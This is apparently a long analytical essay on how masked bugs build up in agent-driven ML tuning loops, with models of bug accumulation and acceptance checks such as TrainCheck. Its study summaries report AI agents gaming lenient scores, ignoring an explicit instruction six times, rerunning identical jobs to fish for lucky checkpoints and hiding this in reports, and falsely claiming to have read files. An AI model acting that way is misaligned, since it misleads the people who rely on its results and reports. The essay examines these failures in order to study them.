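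Karpathy recommends building the pipeline in small steps and predicting the result of each one. A classifier with ten classes should start with a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30, because an untrained network should give each class a probability of about one tenth. A network trained on only a handful of examples should memorize them, bringing its loss close to zero. If a prediction fails, the developer investigates until the cause is clear. These checks are much less noisy than a final score, so they can reveal faults that are hard to see in the score.

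Both texts give advice, and neither measured how many people followed it. Experienced researchers felt the need to write it down, which suggests that many people weren't following it.

### Ten days of diverging weights

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a training bug that nobody noticed for ten days. In 2022 a team at the AI company Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 graphics processors over three and a half months. The model was too large for one processor, so the software split most layers across a group of them. Each processor in a group had its own full copy of the normalization layers, which hold less than one percent of the weights, and these copies should have stayed identical.

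The copied layers drifted apart because of a bug in DeepSpeed, the library that supplied the optimizer. DeepSpeed clipped the gradient for these layers only on the first processor. Adam would have cancelled a constant factor, but clipping shrinks some gradients and leaves others unchanged, so the copies received different updates. The program raised no error, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. Each processor kept using its own copy, and presumably the rest of the network adapted to the differences.

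The damage would have appeared when someone merged the pieces into a single model, because the merged model can hold only one version of each layer. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the damage. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7 percent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 percent after 4,000.

The BLOOM team discovered by luck, while investigating a different error, that copies of the same weights had diverged. They then needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the harm. The team could have known exactly what to expect, because the difference between two copies should be zero at every step, regardless of the random seed. But nobody was monitoring that difference, and a developer's curiosity helps only with quantities that someone records.

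A training bug may not surprise anyone even when it has a visible symptom. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. In one, a program enlarged its images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224, which gave them about 21 times as many pixels and made training much slower. But developers often can't tell whether a long training step is normal, and the loss kept changing as it would in a normal run. Someone who had estimated the time per step beforehand would have had a reason to investigate.

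Jiang and colleagues also found that people who notice something wrong often respond by changing hyperparameters and running the job again. If the new hyperparameters compensate for the bug, the results no longer look surprising even though the bug is still there.

Hardware faults are harder still to find, because reading the code doesn't reveal them. In *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (2023), Adept, a startup that trained its own large models, described how it traced a training problem to hardware that returned wrong results without reporting an error. Hardware or its drivers also caused 12 percent of the errors that Jiang and colleagues collected. A team can test for such faults by running the same step on two machines. If the program is deterministic, the results should match to the last bit, so any difference would be surprising.

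Survivorship bias affects these cases too, so they can't show what share of masked bugs people catch. They do show that people catch such bugs unreliably, even in expensive projects with many experienced members. People do best when they have a precise expectation about a quantity that the program records. When the program records only a loss, and its value is acceptable, a person has little more information than the acceptance rule uses.

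### Twelve weeks of agent experiments at Amazon

The longest account of agents in a loop like Karpathy's comes from Amazon, which ran one for twelve weeks on two systems for recommending books. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 220 experiments. One system learned to find books that a customer might buy next, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorted books into nested clusters, and each experiment took under an hour.

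The clustering agent tried to raise a score called weighted coherence:

0.5 · L₁ + 0.3 · L₂ + 0.2 · L₃

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarities of books in the same cluster at the three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by allowing more clusters, because smaller clusters contain more similar books. At the deeper levels, many clusters ended up with a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The researchers had to add a limit and a further measure of usability. They call the problem metric fixation, because the agent never questioned whether the score was the right one.

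They also set three targets, for coherence, genre purity and cluster size. None of the 15 runs met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflict and that no amount of tuning would have satisfied them all, so the failure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But the agent never raised the possibility of a conflict in more than 150 experiments, and people had to draw that conclusion from its results.

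Repeated failures are better evidence that the agent did not investigate. In one run, the scoring program could not finish within its ten-minute limit, which made eleven experiments in a row fail before a person stepped in. The agent also tried training for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) at least six times, even though it had been instructed not to test this again because it caused overfitting. It kept finding reasons why the new case was different.

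The book-finding system had a masked bug that should have been surprising enough to notice. A wrapper that should have spread work over several processors ran 70 million text encodings on just one, for more than ten hours. Eight processors would ideally have finished in about an hour and a quarter. The encodings were presumably correct, so the bug didn't affect the score. Checking for idle processors would have revealed it, as would a rough estimate of how long the job should take.

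Amazon's team then added an agent whose only task was to review and correct each training script before it ran. In its first use, it corrected 14 bugs in a single script. Some, such as four errors in memory use, would have crashed the run. Others could easily have left the score looking normal, including steps that repeated work or did nothing, and faults in how the program sampled data or averaged metrics. The reviewing agent used a stronger model than the one that wrote the scripts, so its new instructions may not fully explain the result.

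The hand-built version covered only the 17 percent of books that customers had bought together with another book. Also without being asked, an agent noticed this important gap during an experiment on an unrelated loss function and proposed placing the remaining books by their descriptions. The change increased coverage 5.8-fold but did not improve the in-loop metric, so the agent was not just trying to raise its score. It could notice the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

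At the end, people rather than agents doubted the best result. The top version's six suggestions included the customer's actual next purchase 6.90 percent of the time, compared with 3.79 percent for the hand-tuned system. Chandran and colleagues suspected a lucky evaluation date and tested the same model on 11 dates. The average was 6.18 percent, so most of the improvement was real, but the original number was too high.

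### Looking at behavior as well as the score

The agent in *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines suspicious results because its procedure requires it to. It improves the reinforcement learning of smaller language models. After each run, it looks at how rewards vary between attempts and what the model did in each one, as well as the score. It can write new analysis programs when the existing ones don't explain a result. People approve each training run and confirm which version becomes the new baseline.

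One of the smaller models was learning to repair faults in software projects, and was scored on the percentage of valid attempts that passed hidden tests. It scored 30.19 before any reinforcement learning, and the first trained version scored 48.80. This jump of nearly 19 points was extraordinary, since the next two genuine improvements in the project added 1.85 and 0.44 points.

The agent's checks found that the model was using Git, the tool that stores a project's history, far more than expected, and that its responses had suddenly become longer late in training. The model had learned to read the correct repairs from the project's history. When the researchers removed that history, the same version scored 31.04, so its real gain over the untrained model was less than one point.

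Chen and colleagues write that a loop guided only by the score would have promoted the false result. They didn't run such a loop on the leaky version, but the best leak-free version the search found scored 38.16, so the false score would have blocked every later version that didn't use the leak.

In another case, the score was real but the model's behavior was getting worse. Between steps 75 and 125 of a run with a smaller model, the score rose from 29.71 to 33.28, while the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76 as the model increasingly repeated itself. The system rejected this branch and kept one that scored 31.49. If the two scores are comparable, an accept-if-better rule would have chosen the rejected branch.

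The agent also found that the pipeline was cutting off answers at 20,480 tokens, before the model could finish them in the required format. About half of the answers to programming problems were getting no reward because they had the wrong format, which looked like a weakness of the model. In a sample of 700 answers, the median and 99th-percentile lengths were both 20,480 tokens. The fix was to raise the limit. An agent that looked only at the score might have spent many runs adjusting the rewards instead.

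These cases are strong evidence that an agent can interpret odd results. They show less clearly how much this improves the final model, because Chen and colleagues trained each version with a single seed and compared stages of one search instead of running a controlled test.

### Agents that report mistakes and agents that use them

Finding an oddity is only useful if the agent reports it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that worked for up to an hour at a time on problems in mathematics, physics, computing and astronomy. Several told Ganesan about errors in the material he had given them. Two found that a checking program crashed because he had not filled in parts of it. Another noticed that two benchmark files were identical, and one traced invalid gradients to his code.

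The same system exploited overly lenient scoring rules four times. In one task, the agents had to build the smallest possible network that could add ten-digit numbers. They hard-coded four of its five parameters as constants, so that the scoring program counted only one. When asked to list any risks for a reviewer, they included this one. In another case, an agent wrote in its notebook that it intended to exploit a rule for extra credit. Ganesan could therefore have discovered two of the four exploits by reading the agents' reports, but the scoring programs did not use them.

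Across the 14 main problems, 39 of 104 agent runs beat the solution they started from. Eight of those gains came at least partly from a scoring rule that Ganesan later corrected.

Agents missed a more basic error when they designed the task themselves. In one of three fully automatic runs, the scoring was reversed, so worse solutions ranked higher. An automatic calibration, an auditing agent and an independent checking agent all failed to catch it. They tested whether solutions were valid, but nobody had asked them to test whether better solutions got better scores. Ganesan had made the same mistake when setting up a different task by hand, but noticed it and cancelled the job before any agent started.

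Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarizes a much larger trial from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before the studies came out, making 32 corrections in total. After an editor warned about a similar fault elsewhere, one agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and retracted the study. Its method had scored 91.7 percent with the leak and 64.6 percent without it.

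Incentives may have contributed, because the agents got the same credit for negative results as for positive ones and so had little to lose by making a correction. In an accept-if-better loop, by contrast, a correction that lowers the score counts as a failed edit. The trial doesn't show how often the other 42 agents had something to correct, or how often human researchers would have made corrections in the agents' place.

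The agents were much worse at explaining what their results meant. They mistook technical faults for discoveries, and once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. The agents did notice the surprising collapse in the curve, but they explained it with an interesting theory before ruling out a boring fault, which is the error Rahtz and Karpathy warned people about.

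### Knowing that a gain is noise

An agent may also identify a result as false and use it anyway. In InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the better attempt achieved about 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-invented method.

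When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This exploits the winner's curse, since the best of ten runs of the same code scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. In their working notes, both models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left out its own.

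These models could recognize a gain as noise, as a human checking the results is supposed to do, but they were trying to beat a baseline and the gain helped. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whichever it was, people running a tuning loop can't rely on an agent to flag a suspicious improvement just because it can recognize one.

Asking the agent to check its work doesn't fully solve this either. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing code or documents that contained planted defects. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in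 runs where they opened every file. An agent told to investigate every surprising result during training might likewise log investigations it never did.

### What the model can do and what the loop asks of it

By October 2026, the best models were at least very good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. A model or a human expert chose the experiments for eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, and the same coding agent ran them in both cases. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the study used the best human attempt on each task for comparison.

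Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is roughly like reaching in 17 hours a score that took the expert 40. The interval is wide because there were few tasks, but the model is ahead even at the lower end. To get such results, a model has to use what it learns from each experiment to choose the next one.

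TasteVal does not test whether a model can find masked bugs. The model never saw the code, so it could not check whether each line did what it was meant to do. If the coding agent made a mistake, the model could notice it only through strange numbers in a report. Some of the model's advantage might come from spotting such numbers, but the study didn't measure this separately. An agent could also be excellent at choosing productive experiments and still ignore a defect that worsens the metric by less than seed noise.

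Agents have traced an impossible score to leaked answers, questioned their operator's code and noticed that most of a catalogue was missing. So the claim that agents in these loops lack the urge to explain surprises is wrong if it is about the models rather than the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote Amazon's training scripts and ran the diagnosis in EvoTrainer. It left a job on one processor for ten hours in the first role and found the Git leak in the second. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a difference in the model's ability can't easily explain the contrast.

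The claim is mostly right about the procedure. In a bare accept-if-better loop, the agent does not have to state how large an effect it expects, has no time set aside to investigate, and gets no reward for a correction that leaves the score unchanged. An agent may do these things anyway, as Amazon's did when it saw the gap in coverage, but nothing in the loop makes that likely. The claim describes a default that people can change. It is uncertain how much a change would help, since Amazon's agent ignored an explicit instruction six times and Epoch's models exploited noise that they understood.

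The argument also depends on people doing better than agents, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about agents. None of these studies gave people and agents the same pipelines with the same hidden faults. A human developer who checks each result against a precise prediction probably catches bugs that a bare loop would keep, but one who retrains, looks at the loss and moves on has no such advantage. Karpathy worked in roughly the second way on nanochat, seven years after publishing his recipe.

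## Whether masked bugs build up over many revisions

A tuning loop can introduce defects without making its pipeline steadily worse, because later edits also remove defects. Some of those edits are deliberate repairs, and others replace a faulty component for an unrelated reason. The number of masked bugs in a pipeline depends on how often edits introduce them and how often edits remove them.

Let K(t) be that number after t rounds of work, b the number of new masked bugs per round, and r the share of existing ones that a round removes. Then

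K(t+1) = K(t) + b − r·K(t)

K stops growing at b/r, where removals match additions. If K starts at zero, it equals (b/r)·(1 − (1 − r)ᵗ) after t revisions.

Suppose a round contains 20 accepted edits and 5 percent of them carry a masked bug, so b = 1. If r is 10 percent, the number of masked bugs reaches 9 after 22 rounds and levels off at 10. If r is 1 percent, it levels off at 100, but is only at 63 after 100 rounds. If r is zero, it keeps growing by one every round. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured b or r for masked bugs.

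Agents make far more edits than people, but this raises the number of masked bugs a pipeline levels off at only if removal doesn't speed up too. That is mainly a problem where removal depends on people's time. Suppose a team accepts 20 edits a month and puts a masked bug into 5 percent of them, while an agent loop accepts 600 and puts one into 2 percent. The team adds one bug a month and the loop adds 12. If the only removal is a monthly audit that catches 10 percent of the bugs, the team's pipeline levels off at 10 bugs and the loop's at 120. But if every edit has a 0.5 percent chance of removing any given bug, for example by overwriting the faulty line, the team's pipeline still levels off at 10 and the loop's at only 4.

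Edits can remove a substantial share of old bugs by accident. If each accepted edit rewrote a random 1 percent of the code, 20 edits would remove about 18 percent of the old bugs. But agents don't choose what to rewrite at random. In the pretraining runs of *Beneath the Diff*, 74 percent of accepted edits by iteration 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or AdamW's settings. Edits like these would not remove a bug in the data loader.

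Erasing the agent's memory would not remove the bugs, because they are in the code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid all records of earlier experiments from the agents. They still had to give the agents the current best code, since an agent needs something to edit.

### Small costs that add up

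Suppose ten defects each worsen the metric by 0.3s, where s is again the seed noise of a single run. With one fresh run per version and no threshold, the rule accepts such a defect 42 percent of the time. If their effects add up, the ten together worsen the metric by 3s. Comparing four runs of the defective pipeline with four runs of a clean one would then show a gap of about four standard errors.

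The loop never makes that comparison. It compares each candidate with an incumbent that already contains the earlier defects, so each comparison includes at most 0.3s of new damage. Comparing the latest version with the original doesn't help much either. If useful edits gained 8s over the same period, the latest version would be 5s better than the original, and the log would show steady progress.

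The effects of multiple bugs may not be additive. Suppose a pipeline guards against unstable training by clipping large gradients and skipping batches with an abnormal loss. A bug that disables one safeguard might change nothing, because the other still works. A second bug that disables the other could then ruin the run. The loop would reject the second bug and attribute the failure to that edit alone, although the first bug had already removed one of the two safeguards.

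*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reports a similar interaction among useful edits. Its agent tuned a program for spacecraft rendezvous, and the system then tested which changes mattered. Five clearly did. Reverting any one of the other four made no measurable difference, but reverting all four together worsened the score, so the system kept them. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect, and the same would apply to defects.

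### Tuning around a defect

A bug becomes harder to remove when later edits adjust other settings to suit it. Suppose a bug prevents weight decay from being applied to half of a network's layers, and the loop responds by doubling the weight decay on the rest. The table gives invented scores relative to the correct pipeline, where higher is better.

| | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
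| Bug present | −1.0s | −0.4s |
| Bug repaired | 0 | −1.5s |

With the bug present, doubling the weight decay is a real improvement of 0.6s. But repairing the bug now worsens the score by 1.1s, because the repair applies the doubled value to every layer. The repair passes 22 percent of the time with one fresh run per version and only 4 percent with five, so measuring the score more precisely makes the repair less likely to pass. An agent that repaired the bug and restored the old weight decay in the same edit would improve the score by 0.4s, but it would have to know that the two changes need to be made together.

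*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes this as a general property of machine learning and calls it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper applies the principle to input data, hyperparameters, sampling methods and almost any other adjustment. One of its examples is an input signal with a calibration error. A model trained on the signal has probably adapted to the error, so silently correcting it can suddenly make the model's predictions worse.

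"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes an "improvement deadlock". A team builds one model to correct the output of another, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model makes the whole system worse, because the others depend on its mistakes. A greedy loop would stay in this deadlock, because its acceptance rule would reject each improvement when it was tried alone.

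Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and do not measure how often this happens, but their account shows that the problem is older than coding agents. They also warn about old experimental code that developers leave in place because it seems harmless. As an example, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly.

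### A misplaced weight in VQGAN

The image model VQGAN has a bug that its developers found but deliberately left switched on. The research group CompVis published the model in 2020. It compresses a picture into a grid of vectors from a learned list, the codebook. For each part of the picture, an encoder network produces a vector z, and the program replaces it with the nearest codebook vector e. Training has to keep the two close together, so the intended loss includes

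‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

Here sg marks a vector that the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. The first term therefore moves only the codebook vector, and the second moves only the encoder's output. The weight β belongs on the second term, but the code applied it to the first.

VQGAN trains with Adam, and the codebook gets its gradient only from the first term, so Adam cancels the misplaced factor almost completely. The remaining effect is to fix the second term's weight at 1, whatever β the user chooses. CompVis likewise describes the bug as equivalent to always training with β = 1.0. A user could change β and see almost no difference, yet the model still trained well enough to publish.

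In 2021 CompVis added a correction but left it off by default for backward compatibility. Users have to set an option called legacy to False to get the intended behavior. This default was reasonable because a user whose configuration file set β to 0.25 had in practice been training with a weight of 1, and turning the correction on by default would have reduced that weight by a factor of four without warning.

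The default also spread to other software. A project for modelling flexible proteins adapted the file, and idptools' *Source code for starling.models.quantize* still has the legacy option on, next to a comment about the bug. This shows how a defect can persist outside its original pipeline, though not that anyone trained the protein model with the faulty loss.

CompVis documented the bug and gave users a switch to fix it. If a tuning loop rejected the same fix because it lowered the score, its log might record only that changing the loss weight didn't help.

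### A ceiling that disappears

Tuning around defects breaks the stock model's assumption that every bug is equally easy to remove, however old it is. Suppose that in each round, a bug has a 10 percent chance of removal and a 2.5 percent chance of becoming locked in, meaning that other settings now depend on it and the loop will reject its repair. With one new bug per round (b = 1), the number of removable bugs levels off at 1/(0.10 + 0.025) = 8. But 2.5 percent of those eight become locked in each round, which adds 0.2 permanent bugs. After 100 rounds there are about 18 permanent bugs, and the number is still growing.

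Even a small chance of lock-in lets masked bugs build up without limit, unless the loop sometimes tries the repair and the retuning together or replaces the whole component. It is unknown how fast real loops lock in bugs, and the rate probably depends on how much of their effort goes into fine adjustments.

### Edits that pass every test

Ordinary software offers some evidence of how many changes a test-based rule accepts. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, editing only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8 percent of the edited programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2 percent.

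Weak tests explain only part of this. In four sorting programs whose tests covered every statement, an average of 26.7 percent of edits still passed. The researchers examined 35 of the surviving versions of one sorting program by hand and found that all 35 sorted correctly. Some printed different spacing, and others did unnecessary work. An edit that passes every test is therefore often another valid way to write the program, and counting all such edits as defects would greatly overstate the number of defects.

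Schulte and colleagues then ran something close to a loop that keeps ties. Starting from a small sorting program, they made random edits, keeping each one only if the program still passed its tests, until each version was 250 edits from the original. The resulting programs were longer, partly because of useless instructions, and more tolerant of further random edits. If training code changed in the same way, each round of harmless additions would make the next defect a little easier to hide. Agents don't edit at random, however, so this is only a possibility.

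Random changes can also repair bugs. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 versions of each that passed all the tests other than the one that exposed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one version passed that test too. The rate r includes accidental repairs like these, though one success among 5,000 versions would be a very low rate. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) describes earlier research in which several harmless edits together made a program pass an additional test.

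### What ten thousand speedrun experiments left behind

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is the largest public record of agents adding to training code. For about two weeks, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code competed in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that fixes the model and the data. Contestants try to reach a set validation loss in as few steps as possible, and they may change the optimizer, schedules, starting values and some hyperparameters. A speedrun record has to clear a noise threshold, so a single lucky run is not enough.

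The agents made about 10,000 runs. Claude Code's best version needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But the agents "tend to add components and rarely run pruning rounds", in which they remove each component in turn and drop those that don't help. Pruning made up about 5 percent of the runs. Keller Jordan, who created the contest, had reminded the team early on to prune, so the agents might have pruned even less without that advice.

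One especially thorough pruning round saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human baseline, by removing components that were making training worse. The model also retuned some hyperparameters during the round, which may account for part of the saving.

Some of these components may have helped when the agents added them but become harmful once newer components did the same job. Prime Intellect says the agents poorly understood how components interact. Claude Code's final version switches off two components, Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, that Codex's final version, which needed 2,950 steps, still uses. The two components may help in one version and not in the other, or Codex may not have pruned enough.

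Nothing indicates that the harmful components contained bugs. They probably did what their inventors intended, so the speedrun is evidence that loops accumulate unhelpful code, not masked bugs. The speedrun is still relevant to r, because agents that rarely try removing components will also rarely remove a bug by accident. Masked bugs would be harder to clear out than these components, because removing a masked bug brings no visible gain.

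*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) found similar leftover edits after two optimization programs modified agents that find their way through buildings. The researchers tested each surviving edit by adding it alone to the original agent. For the agent MapGPT, one edit from the first program raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for all of that program's edits together. One edit from the second program raised it by 5.2 points, compared with 6.6 for all of that program's edits. The other edits had effects between −3.6 and +0.3 points. On a second agent, one surviving edit lowered the success rate by 7.0 points. The optimization programs' records did not distinguish the useful edits from the rest.

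Part of the reason is that agents often change several things at once. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) sorted edits by type, such as adding a component, removing one or tuning a setting, and found that only 32.4 percent involved a single type. If an edit that combines several types raises the score, the loop keeps all of it.

Asking the agents to clean up afterward removes only some of the excess code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), language models audited patches for code that the task didn't need. Of the pieces they removed, 79 percent were unnecessary, but they found only 29 percent of the 3,407 unnecessary pieces. Automatic pruning removed each piece of code if the agent's own tests and the existing tests still passed without it. Afterward, only 89.1 percent of the patches passed the task's real tests, because the others had lost code for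 behavior that no available test covered. A loop that prunes by score could introduce masked bugs in the same way.

### Code that agents keep extending

Two studies of ordinary software follow agents' code over time. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each in three to eight stages. At every stage the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier code. The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful, and erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. To calculate erosion, they gave each function the weight

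C · √L

where C counts the independent paths through the function and L its lines of code. Functions with C above 10 count as overcomplicated.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human repositories. It grew by 0.0264 per stage for agents, against a median of 0.0053 between sampled commits for people. The corresponding figures for verbosity were 0.0144 for agents and 0.0022 for people. Agents told to write cleaner code started with better code, but the instructions mostly didn't slow its decline.

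The comparison of speeds is less reliable than the direction of change, because each stage adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a single commit to a human repository may change very little. The gap could be much smaller if measured per feature. Complicated code is not necessarily faulty, but it probably makes masked bugs harder for a reviewer to find, which would lower r.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured something closer to b and r. They collected 302,579 commits that AI tools had made to 6,299 public projects. They then ran static analyzers, which look for problems in code without running it, on the code before and after each commit. Depending on the tool, between 7.5 and 14.8 percent of commits introduced at least one problem. About nine in ten of the problems concerned style or maintainability, and the commits fixed slightly more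 of these than they introduced. However, they introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed.

The researchers then checked which problems remained in the latest version of each project.

| Time since the AI commit | Share of problems still present |
| --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

This pattern doesn't fit a constant r. If problems kept disappearing at the rate implied by the first row, almost none would be left after nine months. Developers seem to fix most problems early and leave about a fifth indefinitely. In that case, the stock of unfixed problems would keep growing as long as new commits arrive. However, the rows contain different commits from different periods, so they don't follow one group of problems as it ages. Liu and colleagues found that their method classified survival correctly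 in only about 85 percent of the cases they checked by hand.

Any developer can run a static analyzer to detect problems such as undefined variables. Static analyzers don't flag masked training bugs, so these probably survive longer. The study didn't include human commits for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer problems.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of how fast maintenance problems accumulate from release to release with agents' fixes compared with human ones. The researchers will give agents old issues from established projects and use only human fixes from before 2021. They have not yet published results, and the study will measure maintainability rather than defects in training.

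### Gains that shrink outside the loop

The closest evidence on training code comes from *Beneath the Diff*, which followed loops like Karpathy's for 300 iterations on four tasks. Three tasks were to train or fine-tune a small language model, and the fourth was to edit a program that prompts one. The researchers compared gains on the in-loop metric with gains on related tests that the agent never saw.

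By iteration 300, the in-loop gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the held-out gains. In pretraining, for example, validation loss fell by 0.142, but loss on other texts fell by only 0.058. The gap widened during the runs. In one 1,000-iteration run on the instruction-following task, the held-out gain was 31 percent of the in-loop gain, compared with 46 percent after 300 iterations in the main study.

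A comparison with random search suggests that much of the agent's apparent advantage was not real. The random search chose its edits from a fixed list that the same model had written at the start. In pretraining, random search lowered the in-loop loss by 0.073, about half as much as the agent did. But 78 percent of that gain carried over, for a held-out gain of about 0.057, almost the same as the agent's. On the other three tasks, the same calculation gives the agent a lead of only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

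The researchers also tested an audit gate. Every ten iterations, it compared the in-loop gain with the gain on a separate set of tests. If the gap exceeded a threshold, the gate restored the last version whose gap was within the threshold. The agent was told when this happened but never saw the audit scores. The table shows the share of the in-loop gain that carried over, averaged over the four tasks. No part of the loop used the blind tests.

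| Loop | Audit tests | Blind tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 44% | 41% |
| With the gate | 67% | 62% |
| With the gate and two measures to make edits more varied | 79% | 74% |

The gate alone reduced the in-loop gain by about 5 percent. The gate cannot have just tuned the pipeline to the audit tests, because results on the blind tests improved by nearly as much.

These results measure overfitting, not masked bugs. For example, the late edits to the warmup period did what the agent intended, but their gains were specific to the data in the loop. The researchers checked their measure on two groups of edits, neither of which consisted of bugs. On average, 93 percent of the gain carried over for 12 edits from published recipes, compared with 11 percent for eight edits they had designed to help only the in-loop metric.

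A masked bug could easily leave this measure unchanged. If it has almost no effect on either score, the ratio between the two gains stays the same. If it slows learning equally on all data, both gains shrink together. In either case the bug would not trigger the gate, although the gate might remove a bug by accident, or undo a repair, when it restored an older version. Nobody inspected the accepted edits for coding mistakes, so the number of defects in the final pipelines is unknown.

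The same runs also provide evidence against a steady decline, since the plain loop's final pipelines scored better than the original on all eight audit tests. In the mathematics task, for instance, accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 68.2 to 72.7 percent. The 1,000-iteration run doesn't clearly show a loss either, because a smaller share of a larger in-loop gain can still be an improvement.

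Other loops have produced gains that carried over to a nanochat model twice as deep or, for AIDE², to benchmarks outside the search. These gains should have disappeared if seriously harmful defects had accumulated quickly, so the useful edits must have helped more than any new defects hurt, at least under the conditions of those tests. But the tests limit only how much total harm the defects could have done, not how many there were. A pipeline that gains 8s from useful edits and loses 3s to ten small bugs would pass the same tests, and it would still contain all ten bugs when someone later used it to train a larger model.

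## Acceptance checks that look beyond the metric

Before keeping an edit, a loop could check not only the score but also how the training run behaved, whether chance alone could explain the gain, whether the agent had predicted the gain, and whether the new code agrees with a trusted version. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* recommends a separate check for each kind of silent bug. Some checks take much more effort than others, and some that sound rigorous don't help with masked bugs.

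### Rules that hold in every sound run

Jiang and colleagues, who studied the BLOOM bug, built a tool called TrainCheck that looks for invariants, which are rules a correct training program obeys at every step. In BLOOM's case, the invariant is that processors with full copies of the same layer must hold identical weights for it. Changing the random seed doesn't affect whether this invariant holds, and a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one value breaks it.

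TrainCheck derives its rules from programs that work, such as a library's official examples, so developers don't have to write them. It records which functions each program calls, with what arguments, and how the weights change, then uses the recording to fill in five rule templates. One template requires two values to be equal. A second requires one event to happen during another; for example, the weights must change during an optimizer step. The other three concern the order of function calls, their arguments and their outputs.

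Most candidate rules hold only under certain conditions, which TrainCheck also has to find. Suppose it compares weights on different processors and finds one pair that matches and two that don't. In the matching pair, the program has marked the layer as not split between processors, the two processors have different positions in their group, and the weights are on a graphics processor. TrainCheck drops the last condition because it also holds for the pairs that don't match, and makes the other two part of the rule. If no set of conditions separates the matches from the mismatches, TrainCheck discards the rule. A majority vote would have discarded the BLOOM rule, because 38 comparisons failed for every one that held.

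Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck caught 18 of them, each within one training iteration of the faulty code taking effect. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a miscounted number of steps that ended training early, because it doesn't track ordinary numbers. It also missed a fault in the code that saves the model, because that code was outside the training steps it monitors. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in widely used training libraries.

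With 100 rules, TrainCheck usually slowed realistic training by less than 2 percent, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 2 percent when it had learned from five or six programs. A real bug can still produce a confusing report. One bug produced 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine, and many of the others were reported only because the model lacked a component used in the example programs. Some edits are meant to break a rule, so a loop can't reject every edit that does. TrainCheck also interferes with compilers that speed up training code, so it probably could not have found the ignored window_size setting in the NanoGPT speedrun.

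The incumbent is the obvious source of sound runs in a tuning loop. It should work well for catching new bugs, since with rules from two other runs of the same pipeline, TrainCheck detected on average 91 percent of the errors it could catch. But if the incumbent already contains a bug, TrainCheck can't learn the rule that the bug breaks from the incumbent's recordings. Rules from unrelated programs avoid this problem, although five tutorials raised detection only to 76 percent.

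### Gradient checks and slow reference versions

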